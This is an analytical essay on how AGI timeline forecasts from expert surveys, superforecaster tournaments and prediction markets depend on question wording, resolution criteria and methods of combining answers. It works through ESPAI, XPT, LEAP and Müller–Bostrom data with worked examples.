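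That is some reason to trust the experts more, but the people whose answers produced a group's score may not be the same people who made its AGI forecast. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the tournament had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and most of them did not answer the question about Bostrom.

ESPAI's record is harder to score because outsiders often can't tell whether a task is feasible. The survey counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could make AI do it within a year if it chose to. Changes in the forecasts offer a rough check. By 2023, researchers gave later dates for most tasks from the 2016 survey, so the first respondents had probably been too optimistic about many of them. Of the four occupations in the survey, researchers also gave later dates for truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson, but an earlier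 date for AI researcher.

The same researchers may therefore expect one kind of progress too early and another too late. Forecasts for tasks and for HLMI don't move together. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had, even though the people who answered both surveys had moved their HLMI forecasts later. That is the reverse of the change in ESPAI between 2016 and 2023.

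### Why benchmark accuracy says little about the 2040s

A high benchmark score may not mean that AI can do the corresponding job. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model that gets 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software. Someone could predict every score correctly and still be wrong about how those scores relate to AGI.

The successes and failures are also not fully independent, so counting them can overstate the evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster who expects fast progress and one who expects slow progress are equally likely to be right, and that a surprisingly high score is three times as likely if the fast-progress forecaster is right. One such score should raise the reader's confidence in that forecaster from 50% to 75%, and five independent ones should raise it to more than 99%. But if the same new model produced all five scores, together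 they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

Nobody has a record of correct AGI forecasts over twenty years. The RAND report mentions an analysis of older predictions, based on limited data, in which people tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked. The latest ESPAI median, 18 years after the survey, falls within that range.

AGI can arrive in the 2040s only if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2040. If rapid progress on benchmarks leads to AGI, it will probably do so before then. So if AGI does come in the 2040s, the current trend will probably have slowed down or led somewhere else. Someone who forecast well from 2023 to 2026 understood the trend in those years, but may not be able to predict when it will end or how long the next breakthrough will take.

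Bengio and colleagues compare one possible slowdown in AI with the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. A forecaster who extended the trend every year in the 1950s would have had an excellent record but been badly wrong about the 1970s.

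## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, researchers gave machines a 2% to 50% chance of being able to replace human workers by late 2043, depending on which version of the question they received. The table shows the median answers Adamczewski reports for each version.

| | Respondents given years | Respondents given probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 30% | 50% |
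| Machines can do every occupation (FAOL) | 2% | under 10% |

AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups are very unlikely to have held such different views beforehand. Forecasts for the same date from researchers, superforecasters, panels and crowds range from about 12% to just over 70%, and changing only the wording shifts the answers within one population by almost as much.

There is no experiment of this kind for other differences in wording, such as who decides that AGI has arrived. The evidence on them is weaker because it comes from comparing separate questions, often put to different people at different times.

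### Naming a year or naming a probability

In 2023, 837 people gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years format), and 875 gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities format). Everyone kept the same format throughout the survey.

Grace and colleagues averaged the individual curves within each group. The average curve reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057, for people given fixed years, and after 17 years, in 2040, for people given fixed probabilities. The often-quoted date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups. The raw medians also differ by a factor of two, with a 10% chance at 10 years and a 50% chance at 40 years for people given years, compared with 5 and 20 years for people given probabilities.

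Straight lines between the raw medians give a rough forecast for each decade:

| | Given years | Given probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI by the end of 2030 | 7% | 15% |
| In the 2030s | 17 points | 27 points |
| In the 2040s | 13 points | 17 points |
| After 2050 or never | 63% | 41% |

The cumulative probability of AGI by the end of 2040 is 24% in one question format and 42% in the other. The probability for the 2030s differs by 10 points between the formats and the probability for the 2040s by only 4, so the format matters less for the 2040s.

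The wording affects forecasts about familiar jobs as well as hard-to-imagine machines. Among respondents given years and asked for probabilities, the median chance that retail sales work would be fully automated by 2043 was 50%. Among those given probabilities and asked for years, about 85% gave 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance, so the first group's median forecast would have been unusually late in the second.

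The question format also affected answers in the 2016 survey. In a regression that controlled for region, gender, seniority and citations, Grace and colleagues found that people given probabilities and asked for years expected a wait about 29% shorter than people given years and asked for probabilities, though the evidence was modest (p = .04). They also found that the format affected answers to all their other forecasting questions and in pilot studies.

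Changes in the forecasts over time depend less on the question's wording than the dates themselves do. Even the 2023 group with the later forecast expected HLMI in 34 years, sooner than the 37 years forecast by the combined 2022 sample.

Format also complicates comparisons between surveys. The XPT asked for the probability of AGI by given years, while LEAP asked for the years by which AGI would reach given probabilities. In ESPAI, using LEAP's format instead of the XPT's adds 20 points to the probability for a date 20 years ahead. That could in principle account for the whole rise in the superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2050 between the XPT and LEAP. It probably doesn't, because superforecasters have a lot of practice with probabilities and because the experts' figure fell slightly between the same two surveys. But the difference in format makes the rise weaker evidence that superforecasters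 changed their minds.

Question format makes the gap between ESPAI and LEAP harder to explain. LEAP's experts answered mainly in the format that produces earlier dates, yet their forecast was later than that of the ESPAI researchers, half of whom answered in the other format.

### Why the two formats disagree

A forecaster with a settled probability curve would give consistent answers in both formats, since the answers would be different points on the same curve. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that earlier forecasting research had found differences between the formats but gave no clear guidance on which is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

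Anchoring is a likely cause. People estimating something uncertain often start from a number that comes easily to mind and adjust it too little. Respondents asked for a year may start from the present and answer too early, while those asked for the probability of an event that has never happened may start from zero and answer too low. Both mistakes would shift answers in the observed direction. The numbers in the question could also act as anchors. Asking for the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely suggests that it will reach that probability at some point, whereas respondents given three years can answer 0% for all of them.

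Research on judgement also finds that people usually give ranges that are too narrow. In the fixed-probabilities format, this would make the 10% date too late and the 90% date too early. But the 10% date was earlier in that format than in the other format, at 5 years instead of 10, so narrow ranges can't be the main explanation.

Some respondents probably misread the question and gave a separate probability for each period instead of a cumulative one. A researcher who sees a 20% chance of HLMI in the first ten years, 30% in the next ten and 50% in the twenty after that should answer 20%, 50% and 100%. If the researcher writes 20, 30 and 50 instead, the survey records a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, although the researcher is sure it will arrive by then. Grace and colleagues removed answers in which the probability fell over time, which about 200 people had given at least once. They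 kept answers that added up to 100 unless the same person had also given falling probabilities elsewhere. Some misread answers could therefore have stayed in and made the fixed-years forecasts too late.

People who think HLMI may never come could also have skipped the fixed-probabilities questions, which would leave too many optimists among those who answered. But this could explain only part of the gap between the two formats, because at least 90% of the people who saw each question in the survey answered it. If the other 10% would all have written "never", the median would move from the 50th to about the 56th percentile of the answers given, or from 20 years to perhaps 25. It would have to reach 40 years to match the other format.

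### Tasks or occupations

HLMI covers every task and FAOL covers every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. FAOL should then come no later than HLMI, or very soon after it. Researchers have put it more than fifty years later in every wave:

| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap | Wait for FAOL as a multiple of the wait for HLMI |
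|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap has narrowed since 2022, but only because both dates have moved closer to the present. Proportionally, it has grown slightly. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts still finds the size of the gap unclear after the 2024 wave and thinks differences in the definitions and in how it asked the questions may contribute.

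Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, chosen at random, so the contradiction is in the views of the population as a whole rather than in any one person's answers. The experiment can't show which part of the wording is responsible, because the two sets of questions differ in several ways.

One difference is that respondents first forecast the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) before the FAOL question. They then named an existing job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. By the time they reached FAOL, they had a particularly difficult case in mind, and all jobs can be automatable only once the hardest one is. Many of them thought of work like their own. In 2023, the largest group of answers was computing and mathematics, with 91, followed by the natural and social sciences, with 77.

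The forecasts for single jobs suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years but the automation of AI researchers in 109. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. HLMI includes the ability to do AI research, so the contradiction appears even for a single job. Apparently, naming an occupation is enough to make its automation seem further away.

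If the preceding questions do change the forecasts, they may not make them worse. Someone who has just thought about surgeons may have a better idea of what "every task" involves. But someone concentrating on one difficult job may forget that AI able to do nearly all the others would probably help automate it too. AI Impacts could measure the effect by leaving out the single-job questions for a random half of the FAOL respondents.

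The HLMI question was also the only one that assumed science would continue undisrupted, which should make the FAOL probabilities lower. But the risk of a disaster would have to be implausibly high to explain the gap. Among respondents given years, the median chance for late 2043 was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. For disasters alone to account for that difference, there would have to be a 93% chance of one that rules out full automation by then. The gap is smaller in the averaged curves, but Adamczewski's rerun of the original method still puts FAOL at 20% by 2051 and HLMI at about 52%, which would require about a 60% chance of such a disaster.

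A smaller difference between the questions is that the last date in the fixed-years format is 40 years ahead for HLMI and 50 for FAOL, a mistake from an earlier survey that AI Impacts kept for consistency. It can't explain much of the gap between the answers either, because people given probabilities saw the same percentages for both questions and still had medians of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

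Researchers may instead see a real difference between tasks and occupations. A job involves deciding which task to do next, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility when something goes wrong, and a respondent might not count these as tasks. One of the LEAP report's authors commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that it is reasonable to dispute that tasks and occupations are equivalent. Taken literally, though, the definitions make HLMI the more demanding milestone, because it requires machines that can do everything, while FAOL requires only that people could build a suitable machine for each job.

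The gap also grows in a way that would be odd if it reflected a real difference between the two milestones. In the 2023 survey, the 10% dates were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, ten years apart, while the 50% dates were 69 years apart. Counted from the survey year, the wait for FAOL was 3.5 times as long as the wait for HLMI at the 10% point and 3.9 times as long at the 50% point. If automating jobs required some specific extra step, such as better robots, one might expect it to add a similar number of years at both points. Instead, the FAOL respondents seem to have multiplied the whole timeline by nearly four. This fits a vaguer feeling that replacing whole jobs is a much bigger task, although a sufficiently uncertain extra step could produce the same pattern.

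Asking about HLMI instead of FAOL produces much higher probabilities for 2040 and 2050. Interpolating between 10% by 2037 and 20% by 2051 gives FAOL a probability of about 12% by the end of 2040 and 19% by the end of 2050. The corresponding figures for HLMI are at least 37% and 51%.

Readers mostly hear about the earlier dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six of those gave only the earlier forecast, HLMI, and one gave both HLMI and FAOL.

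Adamczewski also notes that sensitivity to wording makes the phrase "expert disagreement" slightly misleading. Some of the spread in published charts may exist because researchers have no stable opinion, and a purist might call expert opinion undefined. Still, both dates moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023 and again in 2024, so the recent shift doesn't depend on the choice of question. Smaller shifts do depend on it. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 26 years later.

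### Who or what decides that AGI has arrived

Every forecast needs a rule for deciding whether the event has happened. The XPT used Nick Bostrom's judgement, LEAP uses a majority of its panelists, and Metaculus uses a list of tests. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a group that forecast under two rules. In the XPT, replacing Bostrom's judgement with a list of four abilities made the median forecast about 17 years earlier for superforecasters and 10 years earlier for experts. On Metaculus in July 2026, the forecast date was four years earlier under the easier of two lists of tests. In both cases the target's difficulty changed along with the rule, so these differences are not the effect of the rule alone.

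Even if everyone knew exactly how AI would develop, the forecast would still depend on who judges whether it is AGI. For example, careful observers might come to accept it as AGI at different times, spread evenly from the start of 2034 to the end of 2043.

| | Accepted by the end of 2035 | Accepted by the end of 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| One observer chosen at random | 20% | 60% |
| A majority of observers | 0% | 100% |

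A forecast of when a single judge will be convinced spreads over the whole ten years, because that judge may be convinced early or late, whereas a majority forms at one moment in the middle. But Bostrom isn't a random observer, and forecasters who know his work can guess whether he would be convinced early or late.

Judges can also change their standards. People who would have called today's systems AGI in 2015 may want more now, and a panel voting in 2045 will have grown up with better AI than anyone can use today. A list of tests doesn't change this way, but a system can pass every test on it and still not seem like AGI to anyone, or fail one that no longer seems important.

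The maximum cost allowed for the AI also varies between questions. The Forecasting Research Institute allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as human labor, but it counted a capability in its 2030 scenarios only if the computation cost no more than a professional's salary.

The effect of a fivefold difference in price depends on how fast prices fall. If the price of computing power halves every two years and nothing else changes, a fivefold drop takes about 4.6 years. If AI methods also become three times as efficient each year, as studies of language models suggest, it takes a little over one year. The price limit therefore shifts a forecast by between one and five years. That could matter for a forecast near the boundary between two decades, but it can't explain gaps of twenty years or more.

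A forecast can also omit the rule for judging whether it came true. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, looks at the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October 2026 by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last is "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI. The report includes grades for the previous year's ten predictions (two right, five partly right and three wrong), but Lee objects that nobody can grade this one. Readers who think AGI already exists, as some researchers do, would mark it correct before 2027 began.

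### A share of the vote is not a probability

In its first LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute reported the average answers as probabilities, giving rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

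A panelist's own probability for a scenario can differ from the share of her colleagues she expects to choose it. For example, she might be 90% sure that progress will be slow but, knowing that her colleagues disagree, expect 60% of them to choose "slow", 30% "moderate" and 10% "rapid". The question requires her to answer 60, 30 and 10, and the report then presents 60% as her own probability of slow progress.

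Allowing for the possibility that she is wrong makes the distortion clearer. Suppose that 60% of the panel would choose "slow" after slow progress and 20% would choose it after anything faster. The expected share is then:

expected share = 60% × P(slow) + 20% × (1 − P(slow))

A panelist who gives slow progress a 90% chance expects a share of 56%, one who gives it 50% expects 40%, and one who gives it 10% expects 24%. Beliefs 80 points apart produce answers only 32 points apart, so two groups with very different expectations could look as if they nearly agree.

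Converting the 23% for rapid progress into an underlying probability requires knowing how the panel would vote if progress were rapid and if it were not. If 60% of panelists would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 10% would choose it otherwise, the underlying probability is 26%. If that 10% were 20% instead, the probability would be 7.5%.

The criticism came from a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, which compared the question to an election forecast. Predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean giving that candidate a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, a panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and one who is 99% sure would both write 30%.

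One co-author defended the question's design in the comments, arguing that the institute can reward accurate answers because votes can be counted, whereas nobody can objectively measure whether progress by 2030 was "rapid". The co-author also saw nothing wrong with calling the results probabilities, as long as the report added that they concerned the best-matching scenario. Being able to score the answers is a good reason to ask about votes, but it doesn't make the answers probabilities unless the whole panel would agree on what had happened.

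The institute changed its wording by 2 December 2025, after another forum user, titotal, took up the point. In the revised report, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change in its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

LEAP's 2026 question on AGI also involves a vote, but it doesn't have this flaw. A majority either forms or doesn't, so the answer is a probability.

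### The options on the list

In the same forum post, the critic first objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow one, AI can handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. No scenario described stagnation, so panelists who expected it had to choose "slow" as the nearest match. The critic worried that such an ambitious minimum would raise everyone's expectations. The report's author replied that panelists understood what "best matching" meant, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already come true.

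Lists of dates raise a similar problem. When people divide probability among listed options, they tend to lean towards equal shares, a habit psychologists call partition dependence. Equal shares are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing, but the probability each period gets then depends on how the survey designer divided up the dates.

For illustration, suppose a forecaster believes that AGI has a 15% chance of arriving in the 2040s, and that 30% of the weight in the reported answer goes to an even split:

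reported probability = 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × (100% / number of windows)

With three windows, such as "before 2040", "the 2040s" and "2050 or later", the forecaster reports 20.5% for the 2040s. With ten windows, one of them for the 2040s, the answer falls to 13.5%. With seven, it almost matches the forecaster's actual belief, because an even share is about 14%. If two of the ten windows cover the 2040s, the decade gets two even shares and its total rises to 16.5%. A list that is detailed up to 2040 and lumps everything later together would make early arrival look more likely, whatever the forecasters believed.

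ESPAI's experiments don't test whether people pull their AGI forecasts towards an even split across the time windows they are given, because AI Impacts varied the format of the question and not the number of windows. The FAOL answers offer an indirect check. The dates 10, 20 and 50 years ahead divide the future into four windows. An even split would put 25% in each, so a 30% pull towards it would put at least 7.5% in the first. The median answer for the first ten years was 0%, so at least half of those respondents showed no such pull. However, they typed in a cumulative probability for each date, and the pull would be strongest when people divide 100% among a visible list of windows. LEAP said in 2025 that it was running its own tests of wording and presentation, with results to follow.

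Examples in a question can have a far larger effect when the probabilities are tiny. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median member of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when answering in percentages. When asked for odds of "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, people gave a median of 1 in 15 million. A shift like that is much less likely for forecasts of 10% to 40% for AGI in a given decade than for the 1% that superforecasters gave AGI by 2030 in the XPT.

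Some polls ask respondents to pick one time window instead of giving probabilities. Playtech reports that in a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Another 3.9% considered AGI impossible, which leaves about 30% for later dates and undecided answers.

The 66% is a share of respondents, not the probability of AGI by 2031, because each person counts fully towards one window, however unsure they are. If 100 researchers all gave AGI a 10% chance within two years, 25% in three to five years, 35% in six to ten years and 30% later or never, every one of them would pick "six to ten years". The poll would then show nobody expecting AGI in the next five years, although they all see a 35% chance of it.

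People also choose wide windows more often. If someone gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years, the first two years add up to 8%, the next three to 12% and the last five to 20%. The longest window is the most likely of the three, even though every year is equally likely.

In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of respondents said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, which fits oddly with the 66% who said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years. At least 19 of the 103 respondents must have said both. Some may expect the breakthrough very soon, while others may have had a more demanding idea of AGI in mind for one question than for the other. With a sample this small, each percentage is uncertain by up to ten points either way, even if the researchers who answered were typical of the field.

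## What consensus bands are claimed, and how do they depend on combining the answers?

Articles about AGI often sum up expert opinion as a range of years, such as 2040 to 2050, the 2030s, or 2048 to 2103. These three ranges barely overlap, partly because they come from different forecasters and partly because they are different kinds of range. The last comes from the same ESPAI survey as the familiar date of 2047, which falls one year before the range begins.

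### Where "2040 to 2050" comes from

The first range comes from a 2012–13 survey in which Müller and Bostrom (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016) asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Like ESPAI, they called this HLMI, but their version is much easier to reach. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Answered | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
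|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

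Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts thought AI would probably reach human ability "by 2040-50" and very likely by 2075. The 2040-50 range runs from the earliest to the latest of the four groups' 50% dates. In their abstract, they wrote "around 2040-2050", which is easier to misread.

The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on the people from the AGI conferences, who gave 42% of the answers and were committed to general AI as a research goal. The median was 2048 or 2050 in each of the other groups. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to see whether their views differed, but only three answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, had refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

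Respondents could tick "never" instead of naming a year, and 28 did for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages. If they had counted "never" as later than any year, the median 90% date would have moved to about the 60th percentile of the years given, probably later than 2075. The median 50% date would hardly have changed, because only seven people ticked "never" for it.

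Two earlier polls cited by Müller and Bostrom produced similar dates, but their audiences overlapped. In 2009, 21 people at an AGI conference gave 2040 for passing a Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-level research. In 2011, 35 people gave a median of 2050 for human-level AI. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, however, 100 of 123 participants thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do so.

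The 2040 to 2050 range is older than it can look. Müller and Bostrom (2025), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, is a copy of the earlier paper, put online in August 2025, and contains the same answers. The latest ESPAI medians, 2047 and 2042, also fall within the range, but they are for a much harder milestone.

### Where "the 2030s" comes from

RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, places "central estimates in the 2030s" only for prediction markets and for models based on computing power. It gives the AI researchers' median separately, as 2047. The claim about the 2030s rests mainly on the Metaculus forecast of about 2033 and a Substack post that ran existing models on newer data and got about 2030, barely within the decade.

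As further support, RAND cites an "independent European policy assessment" that found AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. That assessment reviewed the same evidence, and RAND published it too, so it adds little independent confirmation. The phrase "could plausibly" also does not specify a probability.

Language models drafted most of the review, so its survey figures are worth checking against the original. The years match those of Grace and colleagues, but two descriptions are wrong. RAND describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, but the survey asked only about feasibility. In one chapter, RAND also applies Müller and Bostrom's easier definition of HLMI to the 2023 results.

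The 2023 survey's definitions don't explain the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL. Both mistakes make the gap look reasonable, because machines could well match a typical worker in most professions decades before they replaced everyone, but the survey didn't ask about either of those things.

### How a range of medians turns into a 50% chance

The technology research firm AIMultiple compared ten surveys and concluded that most "indicate a 50% probability of achieving AGI between 2040 and 2061". This means that in most of the surveys, the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving falls in that range. The sentence can also be read as giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the range, as the science news site Live Science read it in *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, which reports a 50% probability of human-level machine intelligence "at some point between 2040 and 2061".

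The range of survey medians doesn't measure how likely AGI is to arrive within that range. If ten surveys all had a median of exactly 2050, the range would shrink to one year, and treating it as a 50% band would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving in 2050 itself, even if every respondent had spread the probability over a century.

The published 2023 ESPAI curve shows the size of the error. Linear interpolation between its known points gives a 37% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 57% chance by 2061, so about 20% of the probability falls between those years and about 80% falls outside them. A reader who believes the 50% figure would put the chance of a date outside the range at 50%.

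Müller and Bostrom's range has been changed in the same way. AIMultiple turns "by 2040-50" into "between 2040 and 2050" and gives the number of participants as 550, which is about how many people Müller and Bostrom invited. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) lists a "50% probability of AGI between 2040–2050" as the consensus of academic researchers, and a wiki, EA Crux Project, calls it the current expert consensus. Linear interpolation between Müller and Bostrom's overall medians gives 50% by 2040 and 61% by 2050, which leaves 11 percentage points for the 2040s. The same calculation for each of their four groups gives between 13 and 16 points.

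Live Science also reports that the 2023 ESPAI survey "suggested AGI will be achieved by 2040 at the latest". In the survey results, 2040 is the 50% date among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, so even they thought HLMI was as likely to come after 2040 as before it.

Ranges of medians also depend on which surveys are included. By May 2026, AIMultiple listed 11 surveys and gave a range of 2047 to 2061. The ESPAI median published in September 2026 was 2042, which is outside that range. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) is more cautious and warns that experts can answer logically identical questions very differently. Its main conclusion, that most AI experts take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously, doesn't depend on any particular date.

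### Four kinds of range

At least four different things get called the range of expert opinion. The examples in the table come from surveys of AI researchers.

| Kind of range | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Medians of several surveys | 2040 to 2061 | How much the surveys differ over the 50% date |
| 20% to 80% span of one combined curve | 2048 to 2103 | When AGI would arrive, according to the middle 60% of the combined forecast |
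| Middle half of respondents | 1% to 60% by 2048 | How much individual respondents disagree |
| Sampling error of the mean | 32% to 37% by late 2043 | How precisely the survey measures the average answer |

The range of 2048 to 2103 comes from Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI answers. He combined the HLMI and FAOL forecasts into one curve, which reaches 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103, so it is correct to report a 60% chance of arrival within this range. As a one-sentence summary, Adamczewski suggests that experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". That is accurate, but it leaves out the 20% chance of an earlier date, a period that includes all of the 2030s and most of the 2040s.

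The third range is of probabilities rather than years. A quarter of the respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. Part of this spread comes from differences in question wording, but Adamczewski is more confident about the value of publishing this range than about any of his other changes.

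Sampling error is far smaller. Among the 837 people who gave the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the average was 34.7%. If their answers have a standard deviation of about 34 points, the standard error of the average is:

34 / √837, or about 1.2 points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 32% to 37%. The middle 70% of the same people gave answers from 4% to 75%. The shaded band on the published ESPAI chart shows only the first, narrower kind of interval. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the entire chart.

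### Fitting a curve to three answers

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each ESPAI respondent's three answers for two reasons. Some respondents named years and others named probabilities, so their answers can't be averaged directly, and each wave of the survey asks about different calendar years. Someone who wants only the answers to a single version of a question can use the raw figures.

A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. The original method picks the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski found that when no gamma curve fits all three points, this method tends to match two of them and ignore the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point.

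One respondent, for example, gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That looks like a difference of only ten points. In terms of odds, though, the respondent's 9 to 1 became about 7,000 to 1. Adamczewski prefers a penalty called log loss, where *p* is the stated probability and *q* the fitted one:

loss = −[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

With squared differences, the penalty for this respondent is about the same as for fitting 60% to a person who said 50%. With log loss, the extra penalty over a perfect fit is about 27 times as large for this respondent as for that person.

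The original method fits more than 15% of the answers extremely badly. Yet the combined curve hardly changes under log loss, with other standard families such as the Weibull, or with the "flexible" curves that Adamczewski developed, which pass through all three points. Most of the original fits were acceptable, but he says he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones matter so little. The software for his flexible curves is a paid product, so he had no commercial reason to find that they make almost no difference.

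### Mean, median or geometric mean

Each person's forecast is a curve of probability over time, so one can combine either the probabilities people give for a chosen year or the years they give for a chosen probability. Averaging the years works badly because dates hundreds of thousands of years away raise the mean enormously, and nobody can offset them by naming a date before the present. In the 2023 survey, the median wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, while the mean was about 457,000 years.

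Müller and Bostrom's survey didn't accept dates after the year 5000, but the mean date respondents gave for a 50% chance was still 2081, compared with a median of 2040. If one of the roughly 160 people who gave a year had changed it from 2050 to 5000, the mean would have moved 18 years later. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving singles out the survey's most-cited authors because Müller and Bostrom chose them by an objective criterion. That group's 29 answers had a mean of 2072 and a standard deviation of 110 years. The standard error is therefore about 20 years, so the group's mean is hardly worth quoting.

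Combining probabilities is more manageable, but the method still matters. Suppose that five people give AGI a 1%, 2%, 10%, 60% and 95% chance by 2040. The mean is 33.6% and the median is 10%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds, where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability:

1. Convert the forecasts to odds: 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.111, 1.5 and 19.
2. Multiply them, which gives 0.000653.
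3. Take the fifth root, because there are five forecasts: 0.231.
4. Convert back to a probability: 0.231 / 1.231, or 18.7%.

Combining the same five people's answers in different ways therefore gives a 10%, 19% or 34% chance of AGI. The next table shows how each result changes when one person revises a forecast.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 33.6% | 10% | 18.7% |
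| Lowest falls from 1% to 0.1% | 33.4% | 10% | 12.7% |
| Middle rises from 10% to 30% | 37.6% | 30% | 23.2% |
| Highest rises from 95% to 99.9% | 34.6% | 10% | 33.8% |

The mean suits someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right. It barely changes if a sceptic says 0.1% instead of 1%, although 0.1% is a tenth of the probability. The geometric mean of odds changes much more, which makes sense if people choose such numbers carefully. But if a sceptic uses 0.1% just to mean "very unlikely", this method gives a careless answer a lot of influence.

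Adamczewski couldn't use the unadjusted geometric mean of odds for ESPAI because many respondents gave 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the result zero however confident everyone else is. Replacing extreme answers with milder ones avoids this, but the result then depends on the limits chosen. He found that the ordinary mean roughly matches the geometric mean of odds when every answer below 10% is raised to 10% and every answer above 90% is lowered to 90%. Doing this to the five forecasts above gives 31%, close to their mean of 33.6%. Adamczewski considers those limits extreme, since the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

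The median does not depend on how extreme the answers on either side of it are, but it can be unstable when opinion is divided. If 51 people say 95% and 49 say 5%, the median is 95%. If two people switch from 95% to 5%, the median drops to 5%, while the mean moves only from 51% to 49%. This is a concern for FAOL because the forecasts for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty.

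For HLMI, the choice between mean and median matters most in the early years. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the mean probability of HLMI by late 2033 was 18.3% and the median was 10%. By late 2043 the gap had narrowed, with a mean of 34.7% and a median of 30%. The median therefore implies a lower chance of HLMI by late 2033 but a higher chance of it arriving in the following ten years, 20 points compared with 16.4.

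### What the reanalysis changes

Adamczewski changed the numbers by pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers, taking the median of the individual curves instead of the mean, and replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones. The first two rows below come from his rerun of the original method, which is why FAOL reaches 50% in 2110 rather than in 2116, the year Grace and colleagues published.

| 2023 ESPAI answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
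|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean, gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean, gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median, flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The span from 20% to 80% probability is shorter for the pooled answers (55 years) than for HLMI (79 years) or FAOL (792 years), even though pooling adds disagreement. This is because the pooled curve uses the median. The mean can't reach 80% as long as more than a fifth of the respondents give almost no chance to full automation, but the median can pass 80% once slightly more than half of them are that confident. A narrow span on a median curve is therefore not evidence that experts agree.

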